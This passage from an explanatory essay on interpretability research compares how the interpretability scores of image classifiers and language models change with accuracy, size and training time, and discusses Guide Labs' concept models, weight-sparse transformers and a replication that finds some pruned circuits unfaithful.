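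The score falls by 0.007 as accuracy rises from 69% to 81%, then by another 0.037 as accuracy rises to 88%, which is about nine times as much per point of accuracy. However, the first three models in the table are convolutional networks, while the last two use attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Several of the most accurate models were also trained on extra images. The steeper drop could therefore come from architecture or data as easily as from capability.

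Most of the variation comes from each model's worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models have a second cluster just above 0.5, where the similarity network can barely identify what activates the units. Linear and convolutional layers mostly scored higher than normalisation layers. Wider layers also scored higher, as one would expect if they need less superposition. The correlation between width and score is 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers after averaging into five groups by width, but only about 0.25 across individual layers.

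### The peak after one epoch

Comparing a single model at different stages of training is a cleaner test, because the architecture and data stay the same. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and scored it after each one. The untrained network scored above chance. After one epoch the score jumped to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

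After one epoch of training, this ordinary network scores 0.93, which is higher than the average score of any of the 835 finished models. Someone could therefore stop training at that point and present the network as a new model that is the most interpretable image classifier so far.

The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which help a little (a blue image is more likely to show a fish), and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Example images for a few units with large drops fit this explanation. However, the evidence comes from one training run of one architecture, and the score was validated against people only on fully trained models.

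### Participants can win by elimination

The two-choice task has a flaw that affects both studies. If all the weak examples show corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit detects. To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues took two models from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If participants had depended on the strong examples, they should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

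In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is therefore 23 points above its chance level and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. The evidence for a reversal is weak. If scores vary between units as they did in the 2023 pilot, the difference of about 3 points between these gains has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The result also depends on how one corrects for chance. A common correction for guessing divides each gain by the gap between chance and 100%, which gives nearly equal values of 23/40 = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.57 for ViT-B/32.

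The difference between the two chance levels is more certain, at 6.4 points or about four standard errors. It is also a problem for the machine score, which uses the same kind of weak examples. All 835 models score within 11 points of each other, so baseline differences of this size could change much of the ranking. They might also contribute to the peak after one epoch. If early units respond to colour, their weak examples probably share a colour too, which would make elimination easy.

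### Clicking and describing instead of choosing

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice format and used six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models about the size of ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model, with ten features for every dimension of the layer and 38 active at a time. For each of 559 photographs, they tested the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. This makes the features roughly comparable, since they all help to classify the same images. Some participants clicked on photographs to locate a feature, and others described it in words. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people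 remained.

| Model | Clicks | Clicks, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

Plausibility is how well a description fits the images that activate the feature, with chance at 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions are. ViT-B beats all four foundation models in every column, but the size of its lead depends on how the heatmaps used to judge clicks are drawn. It leads CLIP and DINOv3 by more than 6 points with the original method but by less than 2 with the other, where ViT-S falls behind both models.

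The click scale is also not as neutral as its designers intended. A click's score depends on $p$, the share of pixels in the heatmap that are less active than the one clicked. The score rises from 0 to 0.5 as $p$ goes from 0 to $p_\mu$, the share of pixels below the heatmap's average activation, and then from 0.5 to 1. Random clicks therefore have an average score of

$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu,$$

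which is 0.5 only if exactly half of the pixels are below average. For a feature that is active in one small spot, perhaps 70% of them are, and random clicks would average 0.40. People did better on models with more concentrated features, so correcting for this would probably widen the gaps between models.

The autoencoders are a more serious concern, because they reconstructed some models better than others. With the same settings for every model, they explained 71% to 73% of the variance in the activations of ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP, 80% and 82% for the DINO models, and 90% for SigLIP. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this figure and the click score is −0.77. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction can't explain their result, because the models with worse reconstruction tended to score higher. But an autoencoder that misses more of a model's activations may be missing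 the parts that are hardest to understand. If so, the supervised models had the advantage of being tested on their easier features.

### Does accuracy matter or not?

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are unrelated. With only six models, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of −0.48 between ImageNet accuracy and click scores has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.93 to 0.54. If the true correlation were −0.54, as it may be among the 835 classifiers, a study of six models would detect it less than one time in five.

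All three interpretability scores correlated negatively with classification and segmentation performance (from −0.48 to −0.77). Their correlations with a third benchmark, which tests whether a model can identify which patches belong to the same object, were near zero (from −0.12 to 0.12). The six negative correlations are not independent evidence, because they come from the same six models and the three scores largely agree. They mostly reflect that the four foundation models classify better than the two supervised ones and have features that are less interpretable, and differences in training could have caused both.

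Two comparisons within the study are more informative than the correlations. CLIP scores 8 points higher on clicks than either DINOv2 or SigLIP, and accuracy can't explain the gap because all three have about the same ImageNet accuracy. ViT-S and ViT-B are both supervised and differ mainly in size. The larger model's features were more interpretable: ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher on clicks (4.6 with the other heatmaps) and also had higher agreement. But this is only one pair, and ViT-B's autoencoder had twice as many features.

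The scores did correlate with how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image, at 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. This could explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did so much better on clicks than DINOv2. But Colin and colleagues tested many properties on only six models, so some strong correlations could have arisen by chance. In the 2023 data, a unit's interpretability correlated only weakly with the local contrast of its activity, from −0.24 to 0.14 depending on the model.

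The study of 835 classifiers and the study of six transformers therefore don't contradict each other. A moderate negative correlation is well within the uncertainty of the smaller study. They also measured different things:

- **Neurons or autoencoder features.** Models differed on the machine score mostly because some have more unreadable neurons, and an autoencoder may remove that difference. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GoogLeNet layer that scored 0.912 and on a ResNet-50 layer that scored 0.854. The GoogLeNet score hardly changed, while the ResNet-50 score rose to as much as 0.922, closing the gap.
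- **Layers.** The machine score covers nearly all of a network, while Colin and colleagues tested only the last layer. Within a network, scores generally rise with depth and then drop in the last tenth.
- **Judges.** A similarity network solving two-choice tasks can use elimination. People clicking on a photograph can't, though they may do well just by clicking on the main object.

### Clearer neurons in better convolutional networks

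Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also compared ordinary ImageNet models, but among convolutional networks they found the opposite trend. For each neuron, they collect the image patches that activate it most and convert them to vectors with DINOv2. The neuron's "clarity" is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

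$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

A neuron whose patches all look alike gets a high score. A companion measure, polysemanticity, splits the patches into two clusters and checks how different the clusters are. In user studies, the measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually had less interpretable neurons. The narrow ResNet-18, for example, had more polysemantic neurons, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to superposition. ResNet50v2, which was trained more extensively and is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, had clearer neurons. Vision transformers also scored low, but their scores may understate their interpretability because the method for cropping images to the relevant patch didn't work on them, and the researchers used a rougher substitute.

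These results cover only the neurons just before a model's output, where more accurate models may get higher clarity scores almost by definition. Better classifiers tend to have neurons that respond to a single class, and pictures of one class look alike. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. The standard ResNet-50 has a neuron for mop-like textures that helps it recognise both Komondors and mops, while ResNet50v2 has a separate neuron for the dog. The images that activate the dog neuron are more alike, so it should get a higher clarity score, but most people would understand the mop neuron just as easily.

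Longer training didn't always raise scores, either. When Dreyer and colleagues trained networks on a small part of ImageNet for up to 400 epochs, clarity fell, mostly in the first 100 epochs. They suggest that the networks may have overfitted such a small dataset. That would explain the difference from ResNet50v2, but Zimmermann and colleagues saw a similar decline in their ResNet-50.

### The slope of the baseline curve

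For image models, whether the baseline curve slopes up or down seems to depend on how the ordinary model is made worse. Stopping its training early probably makes it more interpretable, at least by the machine score and after the first epoch. Making it smaller may make it less interpretable, judging by ViT-S and the narrow ResNets, though the nine models from 2023 showed no effect of size.

Across finished models, the machine score falls slightly as accuracy rises. The frontier falls by 0.044 between 69% and 88% accuracy, an average of about 0.002 per percentage point, though it falls by about 0.005 per point between 81% and 88%. A new classifier that gives up 5 points of accuracy could therefore gain 0.01 to 0.03 even if its design contributed nothing. A gain of 0.08 would be hard to explain by lower accuracy alone, unless the new model is also undertrained. In that case the right comparison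 is an ordinary network stopped early, and the ResNet-50 that reached 0.93 after one epoch would be very hard to beat.

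## Language models: scores against parameters, tokens and training time

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in language models of different sizes, which gave an early estimate of how scores change with size. The scores fell steeply as the explained model grew. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the scores "plummet". By this measure, a small ordinary model is easier to understand than a large one, so a new design has an advantage when it is compared with a larger baseline.

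OpenAI suggests that some of the drop may come from depth, since neurons in later layers had lower scores and larger models have more layers. Scores also depend on whether GPT-4 is explaining single neurons or directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In one layer, neurons averaged 0.147. The researchers then searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, and these averaged 0.718. The search selected for high scores, so the two averages aren't a fair comparison, but a layer whose neurons score poorly can evidently still contain directions that GPT-4 can explain.

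The score is also a weak measure of understanding. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations for GPT-2 XL by changing neurons' activations as well as predicting them. For example, if a neuron supposedly represents years, replacing its activation with the one from a different year should change how the model completes "The year after 1990 is". Even the top-scoring explanations were far from faithful.

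By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found with k-sparse probing that larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the smallest models needed the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of text. The researchers' explanation is that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss. Small models already have the common features, so extra size mainly helps with the rarer ones.

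A neuron that is easy to find in a large model may not matter much there. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one neuron that detects French to zero raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, doing the same to a neuron that detects French raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### The best neurons and the average neuron

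The two early results could both be right, because OpenAI averaged over neurons while Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that would produce both results.

They studied "Rosetta Neurons", which behave similarly in models that different groups trained independently. To find them, they ran about 10 million tokens through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. A pair counted if each neuron was the other's closest match. They did this for models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons followed

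$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many shared ones, so they make up only a fifth as large a share of the total. The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed less selective.

Suppose 10% of a small model's neurons are shared and score 0.50, while the rest score 0.10, so the average is 0.14. In a model with 50 times as many neurons, the shared ones are 2% of the total. If they now score 0.70 and the rest still score 0.10, the average falls to 0.11. A researcher who samples neurons at random would conclude that the large model is harder to understand, while one who searches for the clearest neurons would conclude that it is easier.

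Dravid and colleagues repeated the matching on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend with size, so having more neurons to search doesn't explain the result. Automated explanation scores did worse on a similar check by Heap and colleagues, rising with size even in untrained models. But the numbers above are invented, and a neuron that recurs in several models isn't necessarily one a person can understand. The pattern makes the two early findings compatible but doesn't prove that it caused them.

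### Scaling laws from Guide Labs

In the studies so far, larger models usually also have lower loss, so it is hard to tell whether interpretability scores depend on size or on loss. Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, tried to separate the effects of parameter count and training tokens on the scores. It describes the results in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and in a shorter post, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026).

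An ordinary language model turns its final internal vector into a score for each possible next token, called a logit. Guide Labs inserts a "concept module" just before this step, which rewrites the vector as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, combines directions for about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". An automated system tagged the training text with these labels beforehand. The second part, $\hat u$, combines directions for concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the model's last step is linear, each logit is exactly $K + U + E$, where $K$, $U$ and $E$ are the contributions of $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$.

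Besides predicting text, the model learns to detect the labelled concepts, keep $\varepsilon$ small, and prevent $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ from carrying the same information.

The company measures four things. Concept loss is the error in detecting labelled concepts in new text. Independence loss is the linear dependence between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$. Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from concepts instead of the remainder:

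$$\frac{|K| + |U|}{|K| + |U| + |E|}$$

If the three parts add 3, 1 and 1 to a logit, the contribution is 0.8. Unlabelled concepts count fully, so a high contribution doesn't mean a person could name what drove the prediction. For the fourth measure, alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's label fits the tokens the concept promotes most.

Guide Labs trained models with the module on two backbones, an ordinary transformer and a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. Each backbone had four compute budgets with four to six model sizes per budget, and larger models got fewer tokens. The company first fitted each measure $m$ to compute alone, then to parameters $P$ and tokens $D$ separately:

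$$m(C) = e \pm \frac{a}{C^{b}}, \qquad m(P,D) = e \pm \left(\frac{a_1}{P^{b_1}} + \frac{a_2}{D^{b_2}}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited scale, each $a$ and $b$ is a fitted constant, and the sign depends on whether lower or higher is better. All four measures improved with compute on both backbones, but the second formula fitted much better:

| Measure | Improves mostly with | $R^2$, compute alone | $R^2$, parameters and tokens |
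|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | parameters | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.89 |
| Independence loss | parameters | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.94 |
| Concept contribution | both | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Alignment | tokens | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.93 |

(The first number in each pair is for the ordinary backbone and the second for diffusion.)

$R^2$ rose from 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.94. The second formula has two more adjustable numbers, which would improve the fit even if they captured only noise. With about 20 models per backbone, that alone would typically raise an $R^2$ of 0.51 to about 0.56, so the rise to 0.62 for independence loss on the ordinary backbone isn't convincing. The rise from 0.56 to 0.93 for alignment is far too large to explain this way. Models with equal compute therefore differ systematically, depending on how their developers divide the compute between size and data.

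Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart, while more text makes the meaning of each concept clearer. Room may matter more here than in other designs because every model had to fit the same list of concepts. In a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, the concept module made up about 89% of all parameters, compared with 4% at 8 billion. If the list had grown with the models, larger ones might have shown less improvement.

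### From small models to Steerling-8B

The company also trained a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, on 1.35 trillion tokens, and compared its scores with forecasts from the small models. Concept loss matched its forecast. Alignment was 3.77, against forecasts of 3.87 from compute alone and 3.97 from parameters and tokens. Concept contribution was 0.88, between forecasts of 0.92 and 0.84.

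Steerling-8B had an independence loss of 1.55, which Guide Labs reports as better than predicted. It is better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by the formula with parameters and tokens, which fitted the small models much better.

The measured value also depends heavily on the stage of training. Independence loss was 1.91 after the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens and fell to 1.55 over another 150 billion tokens, for which the developers changed the penalty on overlap. The loss rose to 2.86 after they trained the model to follow instructions. Changes like these can't be predicted from the number of parameters and tokens alone.

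The measures also did not improve steadily within the main run. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third, then fell to 3.73. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the final third. Concept contribution dipped slightly and then climbed from 0.62 to 0.85. Validation loss was nearly flat throughout the second half, so these measures can change a lot while the loss hardly changes. The developers attribute the rise in independence loss to their training schedule, which masked more of the text over time and gradually replaced correct concept labels with the model's own guesses. Across separately trained small models, training on more tokens improved alignment, but additional tokens do not necessarily improve it at every point within one run.

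### What Guide Labs' results can support

These results show how interpretability changes with scale for one design. They include no baseline curve, because concept contribution and independence loss can only be measured in a model with a concept module, which ordinary models lack. We therefore can't use them to calculate a design effect or to tell whether ordinary models become harder to understand as they grow.

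Three of the four measures are also closely tied to something the models were trained to improve. We would expect a larger model trained to detect concepts to detect them better, just as we would expect it to predict text better. Alignment is more informative because nothing in the small models' training directly rewarded it.

Guide Labs compared its design with ordinary models on capability by training both backbones with and without the module. It describes the module as raising loss by the same small amount at every scale, but the fitted slopes differ slightly. On the ordinary backbone, the best achievable loss was proportional to $C^{-0.060}$ without the module and $C^{-0.070}$ with it, where $C$ is compute. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference would lower the loss of the models with the module by about 7% relative to the others.

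The technical report attributes the steeper slope to the smallest models, which the concept list overburdens. That seems right, because if the steeper slope continued, models with the module would eventually predict better than ordinary ones. The evidence that the module's harm to prediction didn't grow over the tested range is stronger than the evidence for a constant offset.

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size from other companies average 57.8%. Its score is about 10% lower in relative terms, but the other models were trained with about 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), which used about twice its compute, but LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model with about twice the compute, scores 61.8%. The models also differ in training data, so the benchmark gap doesn't measure how much the concept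 module lowers the score.

### Following one model through training

With checkpoints of open models, researchers can study a model as it learns while holding its architecture and size fixed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used these checkpoints to follow features in Pythia, BLOOM and OLMo (a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI). Researchers can't directly compare features from sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once, so researchers can see when a feature appears, persists or disappears.

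In these models, features for particular tokens or languages gradually gave way to more universal ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested a similar change in image classifiers, with more complex detectors replacing simple ones. A judge may find "the word *dogs*" easier to describe than "plural subject", so explanation scores could fall during training even as the model's features become more useful. The crosscoder study didn't test that prediction.

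In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) defined the circuit for each example of a task as the 10% of components that mattered most to the answer. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole blocks of neurons. They then measured reuse, the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. High reuse suggests that one circuit can describe the whole task. In fully trained models, median reuse was 88.6% with their main method but 3.9% when they looked at individual neurons.

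In OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on the tasks was around chance for most of the time, and it declined over the rest of training. Early reuse may have been high because the model was using the same general-purpose components for every question. A checkpoint from this period would score well on circuit consistency, although its circuits explain very little.

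Circuit size depends on the model's size too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithm for a task often stayed the same even when the components carrying it out changed, but circuits in larger models generally had more components. A small ordinary model may therefore have a smaller circuit than a large one even if both solve the task the same way.

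Some internal properties reverse direction during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2025) measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use in OLMo and Pythia models. The number fell sharply at first, grew substantially while the models memorised short phrases, and later shrank again. Although this number is not an interpretability score, a score that depends on how tightly a model packs its features could easily follow the same path. Two checkpoints with very different losses could then have equal scores.

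### When small and large models diverge

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports that a change during training can also depend on the size of the model. A language model's final matrix, the unembedding, converts internal vectors into logits. Xu tested whether the distances between vectors in each layer depend more on the directions this matrix uses than on random directions. If they do, contexts with nearby vectors should tend to lead to similar predictions.

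All seven Pythia models and three models from other families had this property in their intermediate layers. The late layers of the small Pythia models, whose vectors have at most 1,024 dimensions, gradually lost it during training even as the loss kept improving. Models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept it throughout. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from what the unembedding reads. Removing those directions restored the property, so the information was still there even though ordinary distances no longer reflected it.

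When weakening a baseline to match a new model's loss, it matters whether one uses a smaller model or stops training early. By Xu's measure, the late layers of a small, fully trained model would look disorganised, while those of a large model stopped early would not, even if both had the same loss.

Xu's revision of November 2026 has a new title, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and a different main claim. In ten models, changes along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but changed the predictions several times as much on average. This was because they often determined which of its leading candidates for the next token the model favoured. The revision warns that comparing representations by distance can miss differences that matter for prediction.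 Since the earlier measure compares distances, its result about scale may reflect the dominant directions in small models more than how well those models organise information for prediction.

### Do scores follow loss, size or tokens?

These scores don't all vary with parameters, tokens and training time in the same way, and loss alone doesn't reliably predict any of them. The clearest evidence comes from Guide Labs' small models. Two of these models can have the same loss and compute but different sizes. The fitted formulas imply that the smaller one, trained on more text, will have better alignment, while the larger one will have better independence.

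For ordinary models, the evidence about size is better than the evidence about training tokens. Circuits grow with model size, at least in Pythia. Probing for the best neuron tends to favour larger models, though not for every feature. Average explanation scores don't change consistently with size. They fell as size increased in OpenAI's experiment, but in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) dense models of three widths scored 0.57, 0.61 and 0.67 from narrowest to widest. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the trend in one can't safely be used to correct scores in the other.

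An unmatched comparison can favor or penalize a new design, depending on how the score changes with scale. If the new design is weak and its baseline is a larger ordinary model, part of an apparent improvement in circuit size may come from the baseline being larger. With best-neuron probing, the same mismatch usually penalizes the new design, so matching could increase its advantage.

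## Weight-sparse transformers compared with dense ones at equal loss

Circuits seem to grow with model size, so a study that compares circuits in two designs needs models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues compared their weight-sparse transformer with an ordinary, dense one that had about the same loss. Nearly all the weights (the parameters that connect one part to another) are nonzero in a dense transformer, while nearly all are zero in a weight-sparse one. The researchers expected sparsity to help interpretability because a neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other parts of the network.

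### Training with one weight in a thousand

The sparse models are similar to GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and a width of 2,048. They learned to predict Python code written by versions of GPT-4. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Each model started dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

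The researchers also restricted activations, though less severely, allowing only the largest quarter to be nonzero at each point where they applied the limit. One of them distinguishes the two constraints in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, while weight sparsity removes most of the connections between features, if we treat the model's own neurons and channels as the features.

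### How pruning extracts a circuit

The interpretability score is the average circuit size over the 20 Python tasks mentioned earlier, each of which is a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model has to continue with `.add` or `+=` accordingly. Gao and colleagues find the circuit for each task as follows:

1. They divide the model into nodes. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single entry of the vector that passes between layers.
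2. They give each node a mask parameter. If it is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise they freeze the node at its average activation over the training data, a step called mean ablation.
3. They adjust all the mask parameters together to minimise $\text{task loss} + \lambda k$, where $k$ is the number of working nodes and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Switching a node on or off is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient, so they use the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
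4. They find the $k$ at which the task loss is exactly 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.
5. They count the edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The average is a geometric mean, so a few very large circuits don't dominate it. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would average 100 rather than the arithmetic mean of 505.

The score also depends on how well the search works, and a less careful search would make any model look harder to interpret. For each model and task, the researchers ran the pruning 256 times with different settings, and the results typically improved dramatically over those runs.

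### Sixteen times fewer edges

At about equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The ratio stayed about the same when Gao and colleagues varied the target task loss. In the terms used earlier, this is a design effect, expressed as a ratio instead of a difference.

At equal loss, the sparse and dense models seem well matched in their predictions. They tend to do badly on the same tokens. The correlation between their per-token losses was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different seeds.

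The comparison has only one model of each kind, so it doesn't provide a baseline curve. The paper also doesn't report the dense model's size, or whether the researchers matched the loss by making the model small or by training it for less time. Either detail could affect the ratio. When they trained their sparse models on more tokens, the loss fell but the circuits generally grew. If dense models behave the same way, a small one trained for a long time and a large one stopped early could have circuits of different sizes at the same loss.

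The way the score counts edges also favours the sparse model. Suppose pruning keeps 40 nodes on each side of a weight matrix. In a dense model, those nodes have 1,600 edges between them, because every nonzero weight counts, however small. In a sparse model, most of those edges don't exist. The dense circuit might work just as well without most of its edges, but the algorithm removes only nodes. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be better. Fewer connections do make a circuit easier to follow, so the score isn't meaningless, but some of the 16-fold difference probably comes from pruning nodes rather than edges.

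### The frontier for sparse models

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models with different numbers of total and nonzero weights. When they kept the total fixed and set more weights to zero, circuits got smaller but the loss got worse. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and widened the model, circuits got smaller and the loss improved. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer connections.

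The plotted models have losses of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 nats and circuits of roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The circuits that the researchers explain in full are much smaller. They chose tasks that looked simple and removed leftover nodes by hand, and the resulting circuit for counting nested brackets has only 4 edges. A typical circuit in these models is therefore far from simulatable in Lipton's sense, even if it is much smaller than one in a dense model.

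The sparsest model may not be the most interpretable by every measure. In another test, the researchers replaced each node in a circuit with a switch that had only two possible values, then measured how well the circuit still did its task. If a node works as a switch, an explanation only has to cover when it is on. With the total number of weights fixed, circuits generally did their task better after this replacement when more of the weights were nonzero, though the results were noisy.

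The frontier also covers a limited range. Gao and colleagues say that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still a challenge.

### What equal loss leaves unequal

A sparse model needs many more total parameters than a dense one to reach the same loss, and it is usually much wider. It also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run.

Much of this inefficiency arises because hardware runs little faster when the zeros are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built to multiply solid blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training is also inefficient because the optimiser still tracks every weight, including those that are currently zero. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient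 as dense ones.

Nobody seems to have compared circuit sizes at equal compute. By the original Chinchilla formula, 100 times the compute would cut a dense model's reducible loss to about half, and 1,000 times would cut it to about a third. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from other data. At equal compute, the dense model would be far more capable than the sparse one. Its circuits would probably also be larger, so the raw difference in circuit size might exceed 16-fold.

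Whether the sparse model is preferable therefore depends on what researchers hold equal. It has simpler circuits in both comparisons, and it predicts as well as the dense model at equal loss but much worse at equal compute. A developer with a fixed budget would rarely accept worse predictions, while a scientist who wants a clean example of a circuit might. The post on kinds of sparsity takes the scientist's view and describes the need to train new models as a downside that the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

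The two models may also differ in their activation limit. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues varied this limit while holding the numbers of total and nonzero weights fixed. A moderate limit improved the frontier and a strict one worsened it. Activation sparsity therefore has its own effect in weight-sparse models, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 16-fold difference it explains. Measuring that would require a dense-weight model with the same activation limit, and the paper doesn't specify whether the dense baseline had one. The two kinds of sparsity are also hard to separate completely, because setting more weights to zero made activations sparser too.

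Researchers might avoid most of the extra training compute by starting from a trained dense model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists this as one of two ways forward, along with more efficient training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a related approach, further training an existing model to make its attention sparse while keeping its performance about the same. This would remove most of the capability gap, but it changes the model. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only 40% to 50%, so an explanation of the sparse version may not apply to the dense one.

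### A replication, and a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Drori did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. There were one dense and three sparse models, and three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach"
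- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

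Drori's replication compared circuits at the same task loss but did not match the models on pretraining loss, so it was not a test at equal capability. The models also had different numbers of nonzero parameters, from 0.5 million in one of the sparse models to 1.4 million in the dense one. The replication therefore supports a raw difference in circuit size but gives no new estimate of the design effect.

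Drori then checked whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they work the way the full model does. In one test, the target next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A trained model would not continue a story this way, so there should be no circuit for the task. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

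Other circuits did a real task, but not in the way the full model did it. One attention head in the full model picked out the name by attending to it strongly. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

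The clearest failure came from the task with two people. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo. Drori pruned using only sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right about 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have mostly used the first method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, which is what the second method would produce.

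### What an unfaithful circuit does to the score

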